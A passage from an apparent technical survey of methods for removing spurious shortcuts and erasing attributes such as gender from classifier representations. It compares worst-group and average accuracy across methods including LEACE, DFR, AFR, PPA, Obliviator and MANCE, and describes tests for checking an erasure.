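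Neither method can find a shortcut that holds for every example in the data. If every waterbird is on water, no pair or error separates the bird from the background. Text can still help. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) initialize a linear head with the text vectors of the label names, train it, and check which other words its weights have moved towards. They take the candidate words from automatically generated captions of the training images and use a language model to remove those that belong to a label.

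For a head trained on ImageNet, one of the words this turned up was "firemen", which the head associated with the label "fire truck". The researchers generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl with firemen and no fire truck. The classifier recognised the peafowl in 5.3% of them and predicted "fire truck" in 93.4%. It recognised the peafowl in every picture without firemen.

They also removed all conflicting examples from three training sets and trained new heads, penalising them for favouring one label over another on the words they had found. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when they used random words. On a collection of online comments, it rose from 18.6% to 31.3%. On CelebA, it rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%. Their method had found no suspicious words for blond hair, and its list for non-blond hair mixed "man" and "actor" with words such as "hat",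 "dark" and "large".

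## Choosing between average and worst-group accuracy

Removing a shortcut usually raises accuracy in the worst group and lowers it on average. In the two-feature example, where x1 is the label plus noise and x2 is the attribute plus noise, a well-fitted erasure layer raises worst-group accuracy from 63.9% to 84.1% and lowers average accuracy from 88.7% to 84.1%. The classifier's owner has to decide how much average accuracy to give up for better worst-group accuracy, and the layer can erase only part of the attribute information.

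### Why the average can fall

As long as the correlation in the training data still holds, the attribute is evidence about the label. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the best classifier that uses the attribute makes fewer mistakes on that population than one that ignores it.

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) distinguishes three reasons why removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy. First, the legitimate features may be too noisy to determine the label in every case, as in the two-feature example. Second, the removal may damage the legitimate features, as happens when the owner fits LEACE on skewed data. The third reason, which Khani and Liang discovered, applies even when the legitimate features determine the label perfectly.

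Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy when there are fewer training examples than features. Suppose the target is y = 2·z1 + 2·z2, where z1 and z2 are legitimate features, and the spurious feature is s = z1 + α·z2. The only training example has z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Training picks the smallest weights that fit. Without s, these are 2 for z1 and 0 for z2. With s, they are 1 for z1 and 1 for s, and because s contains α·z2, the model indirectly gives z2 a weight of α. The true weight is 2, so the model with the spurious feature is more accurate for any α between 0 and 4. The same shortage of examples occurs when a classifier's owner refits its head on a few hundred examples and the representation has more dimensions than that. In Khani and Liang's experiments, which retrained the whole network, removal raised accuracy by 30% in some groups and lowered it by 7% in others.

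Using a single classifier also limits worst-group accuracy. In the two-feature example, the score x1 + x2 is right in 92.1% of aligned cases, and x1 − x2 is right in 92.1% of conflicting ones, but no single linear score does better than 84.1% in its worst group. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this gap, which gives 8.0 points here. Knowing the attribute wouldn't close the gap, because choosing the right score for a case requires knowing whether the case is aligned, and that depends on the label being predicted.

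### When the average rises

The average depends on how common aligned cases are after deployment, and that can change. Full erasure costs 7.32 points in the aligned groups and gains 20.27 points in the conflicting ones. The two effects cancel when the aligned share is

20.27 / (20.27 + 7.32) = 0.73

Below about 73%, full erasure wins on average as well as in the worst group. The table shows average accuracy for different populations. Half erasure means that the layer halves the weight of x2 instead of removing it:

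| Share of aligned cases | No erasure | Half erasure | Full erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.7% | 87.9% | 84.1% |
| 80% | 85.9% | 86.4% | 84.1% |
| 70% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| 60% | 80.4% | 83.6% | 84.1% |
| 50% | 77.7% | 82.2% | 84.1% |

Half erasure beats no erasure once the aligned share falls below 84%, so a fairly small weakening of the correlation is enough to justify it. The owner of a real classifier can calculate its break-even share from its group accuracies before and after erasure. Predicting whether the correlation will weaken that far is harder. A hospital that buys new scanners might expect it to, but an employer whose applicants come from the same colleges every year might not.

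Average accuracy also depends on the mix of groups in the test set. On the evenly split Waterbirds test set, the unweighted average can rise while an average weighted by each group's share of the training data falls. A reader comparing two papers has to check which average each one reports.

The average can also rise in the original population if the original classifier was far from optimal. If the head had given x2 twice the weight of x1, it would have been right in 85.2% of all cases and 32.7% of conflicting ones. Halving the weight of x2 would raise these figures to 87.9% and 50.0%. Real classifiers may also leave room to improve worst-group accuracy without lowering the average. On CREMA-D, a collection of recordings of actors expressing emotions, the method in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised worst-group accuracy from 59.6% to 67.0% and left the average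 at 77.1%.

### Choosing the strength

To erase partially, the owner multiplies the layer's shift by a strength k between 0 and 1:

r(x) = x − k · a · v·(x − μ)/(v·a)

Here a is again the covariance between representation and attribute, and v is the probe that estimates the attribute. With a linear head, the new score is (1 − k) times the original score plus k times the fully erased score. The owner therefore only has to record two scores for each validation example and can calculate the whole curve from them. In the two-feature example, with 90% aligned cases, it looks like this:

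| Strength | Aligned groups | Conflicting groups | Average | Average points lost per worst-group point gained in this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.4% | 63.9% | 88.7% | |
| 25% | 90.6% | 69.5% | 88.5% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 89.3% | 75.1% | 87.9% | 0.12 |
| 75% | 87.2% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.57 |

The first quarter of the erasure barely lowers average accuracy, while the last quarter lowers it about twenty times as much for each point of worst-group accuracy gained. The original head is very close to the best linear head for this population, and small steps in any direction near a maximum change accuracy little. A classifier trained in the ordinary way should generally be close to the maximum for its own population, so the first steps of erasure are likely to have little effect on its average accuracy too.

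The procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside validation examples with labels and attributes that played no part in fitting the layer.
2. Calculate the accuracy of all four groups at each strength, in steps of about 5%.
3. Calculate the average twice, once with the current group shares and once with the weakest correlation that seems realistic after deployment.
4. Pick a strength by a rule chosen in advance.
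5. Measure the result on a separate test set, and report the average and the worst group at the chosen strength, at 0% and at 100%.

The owner can choose the erasure strength by setting either a floor on worst-group accuracy or an exchange rate between average and worst-group accuracy. With a floor of 75%, the owner takes the smallest strength that reaches it, which is 50% here. With an exchange rate, the owner decides how many points of average accuracy to give up for each worst-group point gained, and stops when the next increase in strength would give up more than that. At a rate of 0.2, the chosen strength is slightly above 50%. A floor suits an owner with an outside obligation, such as a contract that guarantees a minimum accuracy for every group. If no particular threshold matters, an exchange rate makes more sense.

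When the worst group is small, its accuracy at neighbouring erasure strengths will differ by less than the margin of error, so the owner should require the lower end of the confidence interval to meet the minimum worst-group accuracy.

Partial erasure preserves all the information about the attribute at a smaller scale, because the layer is an invertible map at any strength below 100%. A probe can scale the information back up, and so can a refitted head with no penalty on large weights. Partial erasure is therefore useful only with the existing head, and it doesn't hide the attribute from anyone who receives the representation.

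### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, is the main alternative to erasure for trading average accuracy against worst-group accuracy with a frozen encoder. It keeps the representation unchanged and replaces the head with a new one, trained on held-out examples in which all groups are equally large. The published version draws ten random balanced subsets, fits a logistic regression to each and averages the weights. A penalty on large weights lets it drop irrelevant features, and its strength is the only setting to tune.

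In the two-feature example, DFR and erasure give the same result. Label and attribute are independent in balanced data, so x2 doesn't help predict the label there, and DFR's new head gives it a weight of zero.

The first four rows below come from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the last comes from a later comparison in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023). The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they describe a population in which the training correlation still holds. CivilComments contains online comments labeled as toxic or not, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions groups such as women or Muslims. The X-ray task is to detect pneumonia in scans from two collections, and the spurious attribute is which collection a scan came from.

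| | Average | Worst group | Average points lost per worst-group point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% → 94.2% | 74.9% → 92.9% | 0.22 |
| CelebA | 95.3% → 91.3% | 46.9% → 88.3% | 0.10 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% → 82.1% | 65.9% → 74.7% | 0.08 |
| CivilComments | 92.1% → 87.2% | 55.6% → 70.1% | 0.34 |
| Chest X-rays | 95.3% → 64.2% | 4.4% → 59.8% | 0.56 |

The drop in average accuracy varies by a factor of seven. On the X-rays, the original classifier misclassified nearly every case in its worst group, and removing the shortcut lowered average accuracy by 31 points. That average would matter if the two collections kept their very different rates of pneumonia, but not at a third hospital.

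DFR works because the data used to retrain the last layer are balanced across groups. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining on held-out data gave large improvements when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, and no improvement when the balance was the same. Earlier researchers had reported that retraining helped even when the held-out data were as skewed as the training set. Hill and colleagues first suspected that the network's representations of its own training examples had collapsed to one point per class, so that new examples gave a better last layer, but their experiments didn't support this explanation.

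The need for balanced data is also DFR's main weakness. In *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*, Xue, Yang and colleagues (2023) cut that data from as many examples as half the validation set allowed to ten per group. Worst-group accuracy fell from 91.8% to 81.8% on Waterbirds and from 87.3% to 72.0% on CelebA. Their method, DISPEL, replaces each representation in a larger skewed set with a weighted average of itself and one from the balanced set. With the same ten examples per group, it reached 89.4% and 86.6%. A partial mixture worked best because purely balanced data left too few examples and purely skewed data preserved the spurious correlation.

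Erasure might need fewer balanced examples than DFR because it estimates one direction and keeps the rest of what the old head learned from the full training set. But estimation errors also weaken an erasure layer, and no published test seems to settle which method needs fewer examples.

### Reweighting without attribute labels

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), the method of Qiu and colleagues, also retrains only the last layer, but it doesn't use attribute labels for training. It relies on the original classifier's mistakes to find conflicting examples:

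1. Take held-out examples from the same skewed distribution as the training data.
2. Record the probability p that the original classifier gives to the correct label of each example.
3. Weight each example by exp(−γp), divided by the number of examples with that label.
4. Train the head on the weighted examples, with a penalty for moving away from the original weights.

With γ = 4.4, an image whose correct label got a probability of 10% counts 42 times as much as one with the same label and a probability of 95%. The four groups in Waterbirds make up 73%, 4%, 1% and 22% of the training data, and this setting changed their shares of the total weight to 23%, 15%, 31% and 31%. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4%, close to DFR's 92.9%.

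On CelebA, AFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.0%, compared with 88.3% for DFR. The second-worst group is 14 times as large as the worst group, blond men, so it gets most of the extra weight. Increasing γ lowers accuracy on the better-off groups before it raises accuracy on blond men enough. Qiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to find the best weights from the classifier's predictions and the labels. It could not balance the groups either, which suggests that predictions and labels don't contain enough information to do so.

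AFR still needs a very small number of attribute labels to choose γ and the penalty. On Waterbirds, five labelled examples were enough for nearly the full improvement, while DFR trained on the same five did worse than the original classifier.

### Project-Probe-Aggregate

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, turn erasure around. Their method, PPA, works with CLIP and removes the label from the representation in order to expose the attribute:

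1. Project the vectors of the label prompts, such as "a photo of a waterbird", out of the image vectors, and train a head on what is left. With most of the bird gone, this head has to rely on the background.
2. Treat the training images that it misclassifies as conflicting, which gives four estimated groups. Train a second head on the full image vectors to predict the group. During training, add τ·ln(β) to each group's score, where β is the group's share of the data. This puts rare groups at a disadvantage, so the head has to learn higher scores for them.
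3. Drop the added term, and sum the weights of the groups that share a label. The result is an ordinary linear head.

On CelebA with the smaller of two CLIP encoders, worst-group accuracy was 91.1%. It was 70.0% without the projection and 91.5% with true group labels, so the estimated groups were almost as good as the real ones. (Zhu and colleagues present the rule in step 3 as optimal when all groups count equally. The optimal rule adds up the groups' probabilities, whereas PPA adds up their logarithms, so this holds only in special cases.)

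The setting τ plays the same role as the strength of an erasure layer. As Zhu and colleagues raised τ from 0 to 2, average accuracy fell steadily, while worst-group accuracy rose to a peak at τ = 1.2 on Waterbirds and τ = 1.0 on CelebA, then fell. Past the peak, a different group becomes the worst. Anyone tuning such a setting should therefore search above and below the value that theory recommends.

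### Separate thresholds

The simplest correction keeps the original score but uses a different decision threshold for each attribute value. In the two-feature example, thresholds of +0.588 and −0.588 cancel the attribute's average effect on the score. Accuracy is then 80.6% in every group, which matches an ideal patch model but is lower than the 84.1% from erasure.

Setting thresholds requires no access to the representation and very little data, since only two numbers must be estimated. But applying them requires knowing the attribute of every new case, and using them in hiring is legally risky.

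### How the methods compare

There appears to be no published head-to-head test of LEACE or INLP against DFR, AFR or PPA on the same frozen encoder. The closest substitute is in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, which includes the calibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues. That method removes an attribute direction taken from text prompts and uses no labelled images. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the average in brackets, for a smaller and a larger CLIP encoder:

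| | Waterbirds, smaller | CelebA, smaller | Waterbirds, larger | CelebA, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 7.9% (93.5%) | 11.9% (94.7%) | 65.9% (97.6%) | 28.3% (94.7%) |
| Calibrated projection | 74.0% (78.7%) | 82.2% (84.4%) | 68.8% (84.5%) | 76.1% (86.2%) |
| AFR | 48.4% (89.3%) | 53.4% (94.3%) | 73.4% (88.2%) | 70.0% (85.2%) |
| DFR | 73.2% (83.8%) | 80.0% (92.8%) | 89.7% (97.8%) | 85.6% (90.8%) |
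| PPA | 84.3% (88.3%) | 91.1% (92.1%) | 87.2% (94.6%) | 90.4% (91.0%) |

The projection matches DFR's worst-group accuracy with the smaller encoder but loses 5 to 8 points more average accuracy. DFR is clearly better on both measures with the larger encoder. A direction from a prompt is only a guess at the right one, so a layer fitted on attribute labels might do better, but the table can't show by how much.

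AFR's results here are far below its published ones, and it also fell short in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026), which reran DFR and AFR on a ResNet-50, the network used in the original papers. DFR reached 81.2% on Waterbirds and 85.1% on CelebA, while AFR reached 68.6% and 43.4%. The encoder came from a deliberately simple training run and the evaluation set was different, so these results don't refute the published ones. But they show that published figures are a poor guide to results with another encoder, and that the change affects DFR less than AFR.

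The newest methods need no attribute labels and roughly match DFR on its own benchmarks. Li and colleagues' CHORD uses several other pretrained encoders to find examples that look unusual for their class. It checks these candidates in the classifier's own representation, shrinks the coordinates in which the unusual examples differ, and retrains the head with extra weight on the unusual examples. This combines a mild form of erasure with reweighting. CHORD's worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA and 75.3% on MultiNLI, all less than a point above DFR's published figures. On CheXpert, it raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4%, while average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.6%.

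CHORD's ten-point lead over DFR on CivilComments is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues state that all methods used the same groups, but Hill and colleagues point out that there are two versions of the dataset, one of which merges all identities into a single attribute. The scores in Li and colleagues' table cluster near 70% and near 80%, which may reflect the two versions.

Not every recent method does as well. Garg and colleagues route examples through a tree of heads by difficulty, also without attribute labels. Their method reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 92.1% and 86.9% for DFR. They took the DFR figures from earlier papers.

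On this evidence, an owner should try DFR first if they care only about the classifier's decisions, are allowed to replace the head, and have at least a few dozen attribute-labelled examples in every group. An erasure layer is better if the existing head has to stay or if the representation itself must not reveal the attribute. Erasure has an adjustable strength, but the owner can get similar control with DFR by blending the scores of the old and new heads, so adjustability is not a reason to prefer erasure.

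### The levelling-down objection

A gap in accuracy between groups can shrink because the worse-off group improves or because the better-off group gets worse. Xue and colleagues report that an ImageNet classifier recognised 76.9% of cigarette lighters with a flame but only 13.9% of those without one. After fine-tuning with DFR, it recognised 45.1% and 23.3%, respectively. The gap shrank from 63 to 22 percentage points, and more than three quarters of that reduction came from lower accuracy on lighters with a flame.

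*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) connects such results to the levelling-down objection in moral philosophy. Someone who values only equality would prefer a world where everyone is equally badly off to one where some people are better off than others. If a lifeboat can't hold everyone, strict equality means nobody goes overboard and all the passengers die.

The objection applies to erasure too. In 1,000 cases from the two-feature example, full erasure corrects about 20 errors in the conflicting groups and introduces about 66 in the aligned ones. At 25% strength, it corrects 6 and introduces 7.

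An owner who maximises worst-group accuracy, rather than minimising the gap in accuracy between groups, has no reason to level down. A method can reduce the gap just by harming the better-off group, but it can't raise worst-group accuracy that way. Other groups can still lose accuracy as a side effect, but they don't always. DISPEL raised the classifier's accuracy on Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, from 27.4% to 38.2% without a collar and from 70.2% to 72.0% with one, whereas DFR lowered accuracy on those with a collar to 41.0%.

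A stricter reply is to forbid the losses. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining equality with a baseline for each group, so that no group is worse off than it would be without a fairness requirement. (The text has "better off", evidently a slip.) This makes levelling down impossible, but in the two-feature example it also rules out erasure, because even the weakest erasure lowers the aligned groups' accuracy. The rule entitles these groups to their original accuracy, although part of it came from the shortcut and would disappear if the correlation did.

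The objection also assumes that accuracy measures how well off people are, and in a hiring screen it doesn't. Suppose men are more often qualified in the data, so the aligned groups are qualified men and unqualified women. Full erasure lowers accuracy for unqualified women by raising their interview rate from 8.6% to 15.9%, which doesn't harm them. Qualified men do lose, since their interview rate falls from 91.4% to 84.1%. But if men and women are equally numerous and half of all applicants are qualified, the total number of interviews stays the same, so other applicants gain the interviews these men lose. One can object to this redistribution, but it isn't levelling down. The objection applies fully to a diagnostic classifier, because a patient whose disease it misses after erasure loses something that no other patient gains.

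### Prediction sets and the worst group

In many hospitals, the classifier could return a set of possible labels instead of a single label and leave unclear cases to a doctor. Conformal prediction is a standard way to produce such sets. It scores how badly each label fits the input, and uses a calibration set to find the threshold below which 90% of the true labels' scores fall. For a new input, it returns every label that scores below the threshold. The set contains the true label about 90% of the time, and this share is called the coverage.

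That guarantee holds only on average, and Octadion and colleagues found that coverage can fall far short of it in the worst group. With an ordinary head on CLIP features, the prediction sets covered 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of the waterbirds on land. That group made up 2.5% of the calibration set, so it barely affected the threshold.

Giving each group its own threshold raised their coverage to 85% without any change to the model. For a picture with a land background, this method uses the threshold for waterbirds on land to decide whether to include "waterbird". It therefore needs the attribute of a new input but not its label. The researchers compared five ways of training the head, including DFR and AFR, on two datasets and four encoders. Worst-group coverage differed between training methods by up to 36 points with one shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with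 group thresholds. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they fine-tuned a whole network instead of the head.

Erasing the attribute made little difference once the group thresholds were in place. Projecting out up to 20 directions that predict the attribute changed worst-group coverage by no more than 2.2 points. If the attributes of new inputs are unknown, a probe can estimate them from the representation, and this usually worked nearly as well as using the true ones. But the probe has to run on the original representation, because erasure removes the information it uses.

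Group thresholds improve coverage without improving accuracy. They reach their coverage target almost by construction, because a set that contains both labels always includes the correct one. In the CLIP example, the average number of labels per set rose from 0.98 to 1.21 overall and from 1.08 to 1.28 in the worst group. The classifier confuses the same birds as before, but its sets contain both labels more often. This helps only if someone examines the unclear cases, so it doesn't help an automatic screen that must accept or reject every applicant.

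Larger sets for one group can do harm even when a person makes the decision. Octadion and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made decisions with the help of such sets. Equal coverage led to the largest differences in outcomes of any rule tested, because people did worse with the groups that got larger sets. They therefore recommend group thresholds where coverage itself is required, as in an audit or a contract. Their evidence comes from two image datasets with two labels each, so it is unclear how large the sets would become for a classifier with dozens of possible diagnoses.

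## Testing the erasure and watching it after release

An erasure layer can fail in several ways, and no single measurement detects them all. The table gives six acceptance tests in the order in which to run them:

| Test | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of every group on untouched data | Decisions are no better, or a different group is now the worst |
| New linear probe on held-out data | The estimated direction is wrong, or the code edits the wrong vectors |
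| Nonlinear probes | The attribute survives in the spread or shape of the data |
| Probes within each class | The attribute is readable by anyone who knows the label |
| Accuracy on other attributes and tasks | The layer removed something that another user needs |
| The same procedure with a random direction | Any edit would have had the same effect |

The owner should set a limit for each test before running it, and the whole confidence interval should fall within that limit. A result that is "not significantly different from chance" is not enough, because on a small test set even a large difference can be insignificant. If a probe gets 55 of 100 examples right, the interval runs from 45% to 65%, which doesn't rule out a serious leak.

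### Running the six tests

Untouched data are examples that were not used to train the encoder, fit the layer, or choose its strength or the threshold. The owner should report results for every group, because the worst group can change. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) retrained the head of a skin cancer classifier on balanced data. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did.

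| | Original head | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under the original head, so they report an improvement from 64.4% to 85.8%. But the lowest accuracy after retraining is 77.7%, in a different group. The new head wrongly flags 22% of the harmless lesions without a patch, compared with 6% before. (The last row is less reliable, because the researchers had to paste patches onto malignant images to create that group.)

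For the linear probe, the owner needs three separate sets of people: one to fit the layer, one to train the probe and one to score it. The four groups should have equal weight, as they did when the layer was fitted, or the probe can predict the attribute from the label alone. Some leakage is normal. The earlier estimate for the best linear probe was 62% accuracy, with 10,000 fitting examples and a representation of 1,000 numbers. A result well above the estimate for the sample size suggests a mistake, such as fitting the layer on vectors from before a normalisation step and applying it to vectors from after that step.

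A nonlinear probe can fail because it trained badly, even if the attribute is still there. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes such a case. After a network was trained to erase gender from biographies in a single pass, small neural networks predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine still reached about 80% accuracy. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. They now run ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines with different settings) and report the highest accuracy. An owner should do the same, and also check that each probe can read the attribute from the unedited representation.

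The within-class test trains separate probes on the positives and the negatives. The X-ray representations of He and colleagues passed an overall audit, but anyone who knew the diagnosis could still use them to identify which patients had a chest tube. This test needs the most data, because the conflicting groups are small and each probe sees only one class.

The test on other attributes and tasks matters only if someone else uses the representation. The owner should list those uses in advance and set the largest acceptable drop in performance for each.

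The last test compares the layer with a control. Removing a random direction is a weak control because it changes almost nothing. In a representation of 768 numbers, such a direction accounts on average for only 1/768 of the squared length of the head's weight vector. A stronger control, also used in the study of brain recordings, is to refit the layer on shuffled attribute labels. If the real layer improves the worst group more than each of 99 shuffled layers does, the probability of that happening by chance is 1%.

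The attribute labels should be shuffled within each class, so that they stay correlated with the class label. The control then also shows when the fitting sample makes the layer erase the class label. In the two-feature example, a layer fitted on skewed data with attribute labels shuffled this way removes everything the existing head uses, so every input gets the same score.

### What a linear layer leaves behind

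LEACE equalises the two groups' average representations, but the groups can still differ in other ways. Suppose one number in the representation has a mean of 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other. Its covariance with the attribute is zero, so LEACE does not need to remove it. A probe that predicts the second group whenever the number is more than 1.36 away from zero is right 66% of the time. With ten such independent numbers, a probe that adds up their squares is right 93% of the time.

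In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar measured how much information remains in practice. They tested each of 13 language models on three concepts, including gender in the biographies. After LEACE, a small neural network still beat the constant guess by 18 to 19 percentage points on average. Removing two more directions, those in which the groups' spreads differed most, cut this to about 9 points.

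A fixed linear head uses the representation only through its score, so the owner can test the score instead of the whole representation. Groups with equal average scores can still have different error rates. If the scores of positives are normally distributed with a mean of 1 in both groups, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 2 in the other, a threshold at 0 correctly classifies 84% of the positives in the first group and 69% in the second. The table of group accuracies would show this gap.

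The remaining information matters if the head is a neural network, since the head may already contain, or can learn, the functions that a nonlinear probe would use. It also matters if another team trains a new model on the representations. It matters for privacy too, because an attacker can choose any probe.

### Nonlinear erasure with kernels

The older nonlinear methods extend linear erasure with kernels. A kernel measures the similarity of two representations, and using one amounts to adding many nonlinear features, such as squares and products, to each representation. The methods then erase the attribute linearly from these expanded representations. This prevents any probe that is linear in the new features from recovering the attribute, but a probe that combines those features nonlinearly may still recover it.

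For example, suppose a number x is +1 or −1 with equal probability in one group and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in the other. Both x and x² have the same average in the two groups, so a linear erasure on these two features changes nothing. But a probe that checks whether x is exactly +1 or −1 separates the groups perfectly.

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, aims for full statistical independence between the representation and the attribute. It measures dependence by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which for n examples is estimated as

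HSIC = trace(KHLH)/n²

K is a table of the similarities between all pairs of representations, L is the same for their attribute values, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large if examples with the same attribute value tend to have similar representations. With a suitable kernel, the true HSIC is zero only if the two are independent. Obliviator reduces it in rounds:

1. Train a small network on the representations. Its loss rewards a low HSIC between its output and the attribute, and a high HSIC between its output and the original representation, the current input and, if available, the label.
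2. Among the smooth functions of this output that have no covariance with the attribute, keep those that covary most with the information worth preserving.
3. Use their values as the input to the next round, and stop when the probes are close to chance.

On frozen BERT representations from three datasets, a probe could still predict the erased attribute with accuracy 8 to 12 points above chance after the best competing method, while Obliviator brought it close to chance. In the biographies, the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.157 to 0.046. Erasure took 8 to 12 minutes on one GPU. The erased representations have new coordinates and possibly a different length, so the classifier's owner has to train a new head.

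The loss of other information can be severe if the label and attribute are correlated. In one experiment, the label was the sentiment of a tweet and the attribute was the author's race, inferred from dialect. Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly the two were linked and erased race without using the sentiment labels. At the 80% setting, for example, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English. The table shows accuracy on sentiment:

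| | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Race probe reduced to 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| Race probe reduced to 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

The researchers say the skewed sample biased the estimate of the dependence, but some of the loss would occur even with a perfect estimate. With the 80% split and equally many tweets from each racial group, 80% of one group's tweets are happy and 20% of the other's. A prediction that is independent of race must label the same share of each group's tweets happy, so its error rates in the two groups average at least 30% and its accuracy cannot exceed 70%. Balancing the groups before erasure avoids this limit, as it does for LEACE.

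### Following the shape of the data

MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure), from July 2026, tries to limit the damage to other information. Avitan and colleagues assume that real representations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the full space. An edit that moves a representation off this surface produces a vector unlike any real input, and may damage other information for no benefit. The method works as follows:

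1. Train a neural network to predict the attribute from the current representations.
2. For each representation, look up its nearest neighbours among the unedited ones and find the main directions in which they vary.
3. Calculate which change to the representation would affect the attribute prediction most, and keep only the part of it that lies along those directions.
4. Remove part of the representation along the resulting direction, moving it by no more than a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.
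5. Repeat for 60 rounds, retraining the network every eight rounds.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two directions of most unequal spread. The researchers compared methods under a fixed limit on the loss of accuracy for another concept, such as profession when erasing gender. The table shows how far a new probe stayed above the constant guess, in percentage points, with the number of the 39 settings that met the limit in brackets:

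| | Loss of at most 1 point | Loss of at most 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| LEACE and two more directions | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |
| MANCE++ without the neighbours | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) |

The last row uses the same procedure but allows edits in any direction. Its poor results are good evidence that following the neighbours helps. The comparison with Obliviator is less certain, because *MANCE* reports in another table that Obliviator met both limits in only 13 settings.

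The zero for MANCE++ is probably too optimistic. Avitan and colleagues tested for leakage with one kind of probe, a small neural network, the same kind that failed to detect gender in Akbari and colleagues' experiment. Avitan and colleagues also used the test data to choose the best round for each setting. An owner should choose the round on validation data, then run several kinds of probe on a separate test set.

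MANCE is also slower to fit, taking about eight minutes on a recent graphics processor, compared with four seconds for LEACE. It has to search for neighbours for every new input, so the owner must keep the unedited representations alongside the deployed model. If these come from real people, storing them creates a new privacy risk, because the attribute can still be read from them. For a fixed linear head, LEACE or its within-class version is enough, and nonlinear erasure adds computation and storage without a clear benefit.

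### When a method passes one test and fails another

Debiasing can remove gender from most of a model's inputs and still make its decisions more biased. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained networks to predict occupations from biographies, using several versions of the GloVe word vectors. The standard debiasing method, which had reduced bias on analogy tests, projects the gender direction out of gender-neutral words but leaves it in words such as "he" and "she". A stronger version projects it out of every word. Both methods also equalise pairs such as "he" and "she" so that they differ at most in gender. In the stronger version, the two words end up with identical vectors.

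| Word vectors | Accuracy on occupation | Gap in true positive rates | Probe for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Standard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |
| Projection of all words only | 81.5% | 0.103 | – |

Standard debiasing widened the gap by about 30%. Prost and colleagues attribute this to the removal of noise. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small, irregular gender components had been masking the clear signal from the few gendered words. Removing those components from the neutral words made the signal easier to detect. Projection alone didn't reduce the gap either, even when applied to every word. The paper gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

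Erasing just before a linear head avoids this problem because no trained network follows the erasure layer. An owner who erases earlier does face it and should run the tests on both the vectors that reach the head and the final decisions.

Bias metrics can also improve while the attribute stays readable. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) applied three debiasing methods to the language models BERT-large and ALBERT-large. One method, Sent-debias, resembles an erasure layer because it subtracts gender directions from the model's output. On BERT-large, one standard bias metric showed a large improvement from another of the methods and harm from Sent-debias, while a second standard metric showed the reverse.

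The researchers then trained a linear classifier on gendered words and tested it on words with a gender stereotype, such as "nurse" and "engineer". The classifier was much less confident after Sent-debias, but on ALBERT-large it still assigned the words to their stereotyped gender almost as accurately as before. Sent-debias would look successful here if we measured only the strength of the association, but a new head could still use the information by giving it more weight.

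None of the three methods consistently narrowed the gap in true positive rates for occupations. But Sent-debias made predictions change less when Tokpo and colleagues swapped the gendered words in a biography, so two tests of the same decisions can give conflicting results. Deleting or swapping gendered words in the classifier's own training data narrowed the gap more than any of the three methods.

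### Damage to other attributes

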